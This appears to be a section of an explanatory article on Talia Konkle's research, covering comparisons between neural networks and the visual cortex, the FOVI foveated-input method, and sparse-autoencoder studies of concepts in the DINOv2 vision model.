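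Linsley and colleagues also recommend making the training images more like the experience of a developing animal. But their results partly conflict with those of Conwell and colleagues. Among the more accurate networks, Linsley and colleagues found that no design choice, including the variety of the training data, explained the differences in brain match. The conflict may come from the methods, since Linsley and colleagues studied monkey neurons and did not control for other differences between the networks, whereas Conwell and colleagues studied human fMRI and held other properties constant.

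Conwell and colleagues also found that networks with clearly different representations could predict the brain equally well, and they suspect that the standard methods for linking networks to brains are too flexible. This also weakens the lab's own claims, because if almost any good network can fit the data, "just as strong" is not much evidence that label-free learning resembles what people do. Too much flexibility would not explain away Linsley and colleagues' result, because a flexible method should hide differences between networks, so a decline that still shows up is hard to dismiss. Their test of which parts of a picture matter also did not involve fitting networks to neurons.

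A 2025 paper by Colin Conwell, Konkle and others reported that large language models accurately predict visual brain responses in humans and other primates. A model that learned from text can hardly process an image as the visual system does, so accurate prediction is not enough to show a shared mechanism. The positive weights in the 2024 study were one attempt at a stricter test. In 2025, Prince, Konkle and others presented experiments in which altered images revealed differences between networks and inferotemporal neurons that did not show up in the usual scores.

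Konkle claims only a coarse likeness between networks and brains. The questions she listed for McDonough included whether fitting models to neural data would improve them and whether new designs could predict the brain better. Linsley and colleagues took a related approach and report that networks matched inferotemporal neurons better when trained to rely on the parts of a picture that people use.

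### Building in the eye's uneven resolution

Konkle's lab has also tried to make networks more like the visual system by changing how they take in an image. People see fine detail only at the center of gaze, using a part of the retina called the fovea, and move their eyes to see other things clearly. Most networks sample the whole image evenly. *FOVI* (Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle, 2026) introduced a "foveated" input that networks of different designs can use. Konkle had worked on foveated networks since at least 2020, when she and Arturo Deza released a paper on them.

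Blauch and colleagues estimate that if the first visual area of the cortex processed the whole scene as finely as it processes the center, it would be 1.2 meters long, about 25 times its actual length. If it kept its size and used its finest resolution everywhere, people would see a patch only three degrees wide.

FOVI imitates the brain's compromise with the formula M(r) = 1/(r + a), where r is the distance from the center of gaze, M is how much cortex each bit of the view receives, and a sets how uneven the sampling is. Adding up M from the center outward gives a distance across the cortex that grows as log(r + a). FOVI samples at equal steps along that distance, so the gaps between samples in the image grow in proportion to r + a. With a = 0.5, the gaps eight degrees from the center are 17 times as wide as those at the center. A very large a makes the sampling almost even.

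Ordinary networks need a square grid to slide a small filter across an image, and these samples do not form one. FOVI groups each sample with its nearest neighbors on the cortex-like surface and fits the same learned filter to every group. The filter covers a small area at the center of gaze and a larger one farther out, much as neurons in the primate visual system do.

Blauch and colleagues limited a network similar to AlexNet to about 4,096 samples per look from pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. After 20 looks at random points near the center, moderately uneven sampling gave better recognition than even sampling. Part of the reason seems to be that ImageNet photographs usually have the important object in the middle.

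They also adapted two sizes of DINOv3, a large vision model that Meta trained without labels. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the computation needed per image.

| Model and sampling | Looks | Pixels sampled | Billions of operations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, full resolution | 1 | 50,176 | 172.4 | 87.1% |
| Larger model, foveated | 1 | 3,976 | 58.4 | 84.4% |
| Larger model, foveated | 3 | 11,928 | 175.3 | 85.3% |
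| Smaller model, full resolution | 1 | 50,176 | 6.2 | 79.4% |
| Smaller model, foveated | 1 | 3,976 | 2.0 | 70.0% |
| Smaller model, even low resolution | 1 | 4,096 | 2.0 | 69.3% |

With a single look, the larger model keeps 97% of its accuracy while using 8% of the pixels and a third of the computation. Processing time falls by just over half. Taking three looks eliminates the saving in computation and adds less than one percentage point of accuracy. The smaller model loses much more accuracy, and foveating the picture improves on shrinking it by only 0.7 points.

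The savings could matter more for high-resolution images, where the computation required by models like DINOv3 rises steeply, and for robots that have to choose where to look. Blauch also works for the chip company NVIDIA, which is developing extensions of FOVI. So far the researchers have tested FOVI only on recognizing what a picture shows, not on finding or outlining objects within one. They suggest using it to model human peripheral vision, but they have compared it with biology only on the size and shape of the area each unit responds to. They haven't tested whether a foveated network predicts brain activity better.

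## The Kempner Institute and the search for concepts in vision models

Comparing networks with brains shows how similar their responses are, but not what the networks have learned to detect. Konkle has studied what they detect since about 2024, mostly with researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute. They search a network's activity for concepts, meaning recurring patterns that a person can try to name, such as "rabbit's ear" or "edge of an object".

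### The institute and its fellows

The Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence brings together people who study brains and people who build or analyze AI. Its premise is that AI will need principles that brains already use, and that theories developed for AI can help explain brains. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pledged $500 million for it in December 2021. The pledge covers 15 years, as Soshi reported in The Harvard Crimson. Harvard celebrated the institute's launch in September 2022, according to Harvard Magazine's *Human and Machine Intelligence* (2022).

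Konkle is one of the institute's associate faculty, Harvard professors who keep their posts in other departments. Konkle held the role by September 2023, according to the Harvard Mind Brain Behavior Initiative. Associate faculty help choose research fellows, mentor students, host seminar speakers and sit on committees, John (2025) writes in *Community Spotlight*. The latest appointments are for three-year terms, John (2026) reports in *Nada Amin, Sitan Chen Appointed Kempner Institute Associate Faculty Members*.

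In March 2025 Konkle told John that the fellows had brought expertise in areas where she could not normally recruit a postdoc, and that her lab is "a transformed place when they join."

Thomas Fel became a fellow in 2024. His doctoral adviser was Thomas Serre of Brown University, one of the researchers who argue that better AI no longer means better models of biology. By February 2026, Fel was about to join Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In an interview with Lang (2026) for *A Beautiful Puzzle*, he named Konkle, Demba Ba and Martin Wattenberg as his advisers. Ba is a Harvard professor of electrical engineering, and Wattenberg works at both Harvard and Google DeepMind.

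Fel led the two main papers from this collaboration, sharing first authorship with Ekdeep Singh Lubana on one and Binxu Wang on the other. Konkle is last author of the paper with Lubana, usually the place of a senior researcher who supervised the work, and her doctoral student Jacob Prince is third. On the paper with Wang, she is ninth of eleven authors, followed by Ba and Wattenberg. Fel told Lang that he set out with Ba to connect interpretability with dictionary learning, the mathematical method behind both papers. Konkle was therefore one of three senior researchers behind this work, and she shares credit for its methods.

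Wattenberg's funding included a grant from OpenAI's Superalignment program, which supported research on keeping very capable AI under control. Konkle's website, where she sets out her research aims, does not mention AI safety, risk or governance.

### Finding a dictionary

Both papers examine DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, which Meta also trained without labels. The model cuts a picture into small square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, 768 in the version studied here. Each number is the output of one unit. Single units in such networks often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers look for patterns spread across many units.

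Dictionary learning looks for a set of basic patterns from which every observed activity pattern can be rebuilt using only a few. If a is the activity for one patch, the goal is

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

where the d's are the dictionary entries and the z's are how much of each entry the patch contains. Nearly all the z's must be zero, and none may be negative. Each entry is a candidate concept.

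A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this by calculating the z's from a, keeping only the largest few and using them to rebuild a. Training adjusts the calculation and the dictionary together to reduce the error. Older methods solve much the same problem, but sparse autoencoders can run on modern deep learning hardware and software, and for DINOv2 they have to handle about 250 million patches in each pass through the images.

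Two runs of the same autoencoder on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Archetypal SAE* by changing only the random numbers at the start of training. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries to make the overall match as close as possible, then averaged the similarity of the pairs. Identical dictionaries would score 1. TopK, a widely used kind of autoencoder, scored 0.54 on DINOv2. In one example, the second most important concept for recognizing rabbits had no good counterpart in another run.

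Fel and colleagues say that roughly half the concepts survive from one run to the next and the rest are new. An average of 0.54 could also mean that most of them changed somewhat. Either way, a concept that a researcher reports finding in a model may have appeared only by chance in one run.

### Keeping the entries close to real activity

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can place its dictionary entries anywhere in the 768-dimensional space, including in regions where no image produces activity. Many different arrangements reconstruct the data about equally well, so small differences at the start of training can lead to very different dictionaries.

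Fel and colleagues reduced this freedom by adapting archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman published in 1994. Every dictionary entry has to lie within the convex hull of the activity patterns that real images produce in the model, which means that each entry is a weighted average of those patterns. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For three points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the triangle between them.

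The researchers could not learn a weight for each of the hundreds of millions of patches, so they grouped the patches into 32,000 clusters and used the cluster centers instead. Averages of centers cannot reach the most extreme patterns, so they also let each dictionary entry step slightly outside the hull. The dictionary is D = WC + Λ, where C holds the centers, W the weights and Λ the small permitted step. The table compares this relaxed version with other methods on DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 entries.

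| Method | Variation in activity rebuilt | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF, an older method | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Early sparse autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The new method is about as consistent as the older one and rebuilds the activity about as well as TopK. Some of the consistency between runs may come from how training begins. In the published pseudocode, every dictionary entry starts at a cluster center, so runs that use the same centers start with the same dictionary.

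A method could make the same mistake on every run, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether the concepts were right. They made collages of four objects each, such as gems, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They ran the collages through a vision model and trained autoencoders with as many entries as there were objects in the set. Then they checked whether a single entry could indicate if a given object was present. With DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal version was right 94% of the time and TopK 81%. TopK did poorly, since always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time if the objects were equally common.

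Another test measured how closely dictionary entries matched the directions that trained classifiers use to tell categories apart. The archetypal versions usually did much better than TopK, but the amount of relaxation mattered. With a 512-entry dictionary for the ConvNeXt network, the loosest version scored 0.12, below TopK's 0.17. With 32,000 entries, it scored 0.56, while TopK still scored 0.17.

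The collages had known ingredients, but nobody has a list of the true concepts in DINOv2. Fel later worked on this problem without Konkle. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, note that changing the dictionary's size or the number of active entries can also produce very different concepts. They propose checking whether a few entries can be combined to recover concepts that people have labeled. This check can expose a bad dictionary, but it can't confirm the many entries that match no human label.

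### What DINOv2 uses for different tasks

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the archetypal method and about 1.4 million ImageNet photographs to extract 32,000 concepts from DINOv2. The concepts are online for anyone to browse. Only 8 concepts are active for each image patch, but together they reconstruct more than 88% of the variation in the model's activity.

The researchers then asked which concepts matter for which task. Engineers usually adapt DINOv2 to a task by training a simple readout that takes a weighted sum of its activity. Because the dictionary rebuilds that activity from concepts, the researchers could convert the readout's weights into weights on concepts. They calculated each concept's importance to the task by multiplying its average activity by its weight.

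Classification, or naming what a picture shows, draws on a broad range of concepts. For many categories, the most important ones include what the researchers call an "Elsewhere" concept, which is active across the picture except on the object. It disappears when the researchers mask the object, so it isn't simply a background detector. They interpret it as a kind of negation, meaning that the picture contains a rabbit, but not here. The conference version, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious and adds that the model may just be spreading its evidence for the rabbit over other patches. Either way, someone who looked only at where the concept is active would wrongly conclude that the model recognizes rabbits by the grass around them.

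For segmentation, which means dividing a picture into its objects and regions, the 50 most important concepts all follow outlines, such as the edge of an animal's ear or of a tower.

To study depth estimation, the researchers altered pictures to remove some cues and keep others, for example by blurring away shadows. The important concepts fell into three main groups, one depending on perspective lines, one on shadows, and one on changes in texture or sharpness. The groups overlap because some concepts depend on several cues. Vision scientists have long known that people judge depth from such cues in flat pictures. DINOv2 was not trained to estimate depth, though the readout was.

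DINOv2 also has four "registers", extra slots that belong to no particular patch. Hundreds of concepts are active only in the registers and seem to represent properties of the whole picture, such as its lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

### Are the concepts evenly spread?

Sparse autoencoders are based on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network stores many more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, with only a few features active at a time. The directions should be nearly perpendicular, so that reading one feature picks up little of the others. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The ideal is a Grassmannian frame, a set of directions arranged so that the largest overlap between any two is as small as possible.

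In February 2026, Fel told Lang that the models' geometry resembles a Grassmannian frame, and compared it with the even spacing of pores on a pollen grain and of electrons on a sphere. But *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which had come out four months earlier, reports clear departures from that ideal in DINOv2. Although most pairs of concepts are nearly independent, as the comparison suggests, Fel and colleagues found that the dictionary as a whole is further from the ideal than a set of random directions would be.

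Some concepts form tight clusters, especially those that serve the same task. Others come in pairs, such as white and black shirts, that point in opposite directions along one line. The dictionary uses some dimensions heavily and others hardly at all. Not every feature is sparse, since three concepts are active across the whole image collection. They encode whether a patch is at the left, right or bottom of the picture.

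The clusters and the uneven use of dimensions are weaker evidence about DINOv2 than they first appear, because the method itself may have produced some of this pattern. Dictionary entries that must stay close to real activity cannot spread out freely. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues compared archetypal and TopK dictionaries for the same model and found more overlap between entries in the archetypal one (0.97 against 0.73 on their measure). By one estimate, the archetypal dictionary effectively filled 6 dimensions and the TopK dictionary 142, though another estimate gave 310 and 372.

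Evidence that does not rely on a dictionary is more persuasive. Fel and colleagues found that activity across all the patches in a single picture varies smoothly over a few dimensions, following the shapes of objects. The pattern remained when they removed the information about position, so it does not only reflect where each patch is.

### Sums of weighted averages

Fel and colleagues propose another picture, in which concepts are landmarks rather than directions. A patch might be near "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colors and "fluffy" among the textures. The model takes a weighted average of the landmarks within each group, then adds the averages to get the patch's activity. The possible averages for each group fill the convex hull of its landmarks. Adding every point of one hull to every point of another gives a Minkowski sum, so the researchers named their proposal the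 Minkowski representation hypothesis.

The idea comes partly from how DINOv2 passes information between patches of a picture, using "attention heads". Each head takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the patches, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the model adds the outputs of several heads. Fel and colleagues prove that this produces sums of the proposed kind. But the vectors come from the picture being processed, so the proof doesn't give a fixed "rabbit" landmark that all pictures share. The proof also leaves out other steps in the network that are not simple averages or sums.

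If the hypothesis is right, even a perfect record of one layer's activity may not reveal the concepts behind it. A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose that the animal landmarks are rabbit at (1, 0) and fox at (0, 1), and the color landmarks are brown at (2, 0) and white at (0, 2). A patch that is 75% rabbit and 25% fox, and half brown and half white, is at

(0.75, 0.25) + (1, 1) = (1.75, 1.25).

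A patch that is 25% rabbit and 75% fox, and 75% brown and 25% white, is at

(0.25, 0.75) + (1.5, 0.5) = (1.75, 1.25).

Both descriptions give the same point, so nobody could tell from it alone whether the patch was mostly rabbit or mostly fox. Such ties would be less common with 768 dimensions and known landmarks. But researchers do not know the landmarks, and Fel and colleagues show that different sets of hulls can generally add up to the same shape. They suggest using information from inside the network, such as the weights and output of each attention head, to work out the parts.

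The hypothesis also matters for steering, in which researchers push a model's activity toward a concept to change what the model does. If a concept is a landmark rather than a direction in which one can keep pushing, going past it leads to activity that no real picture produces. This might explain why stronger steering often stops helping or backfires.

Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. In one test, they drew straight lines between the activity of different patches and found that the lines soon left the region that real patches occupy, while paths through neighboring patches stayed inside. They count this in favor of the hypothesis, but a sum of convex hulls is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points should never leave it. The researchers allow different pictures to use different groups of landmarks, which could create gaps, but that flexibility also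 makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

In another test, weighted averages of only ten landmarks rebuilt the patches of a picture at least as well as a sparse autoencoder did. That is impressive for such a restrictive method, but the landmarks could change with each picture, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all of them.

### Can people understand the concepts?

A concept does little to explain a model if people misread it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well 377 people understood features from six vision models. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. Others described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

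DINOv2 scored lowest on the clicking task, at 71 on a scale where 50 is chance. A model of the same size trained with labels scored 86. People also agreed least about what DINOv2's features were, and their descriptions fit the pictures worse than for every other model but one. Yet they were more confident about DINOv2 than about any other model, with an average rating of 3.68.

This is a reason for caution about names like "border concept", which began with researchers looking at pictures and deciding what they had in common. The Elsewhere and depth concepts have more support because the researchers also altered the pictures and measured what changed.

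Features that were active in a small, definite area were easier to understand. Across the six models, this property correlated with scores on the clicking task at 0.91, though six is a very small sample. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, scored almost 80. An Elsewhere concept, which covers everything but the object, would presumably be among the hardest to understand.

Colin and colleagues trained their own TopK autoencoders, with 7,680 features for DINOv2, so they did not test the 32,000 archetypal concepts. Those concepts may be easier to understand, since Fel and colleagues found that their method separated a rabbit's ears, face and paws more neatly than TopK did. Repeating the experiment on the archetypal dictionary would show whether they are.
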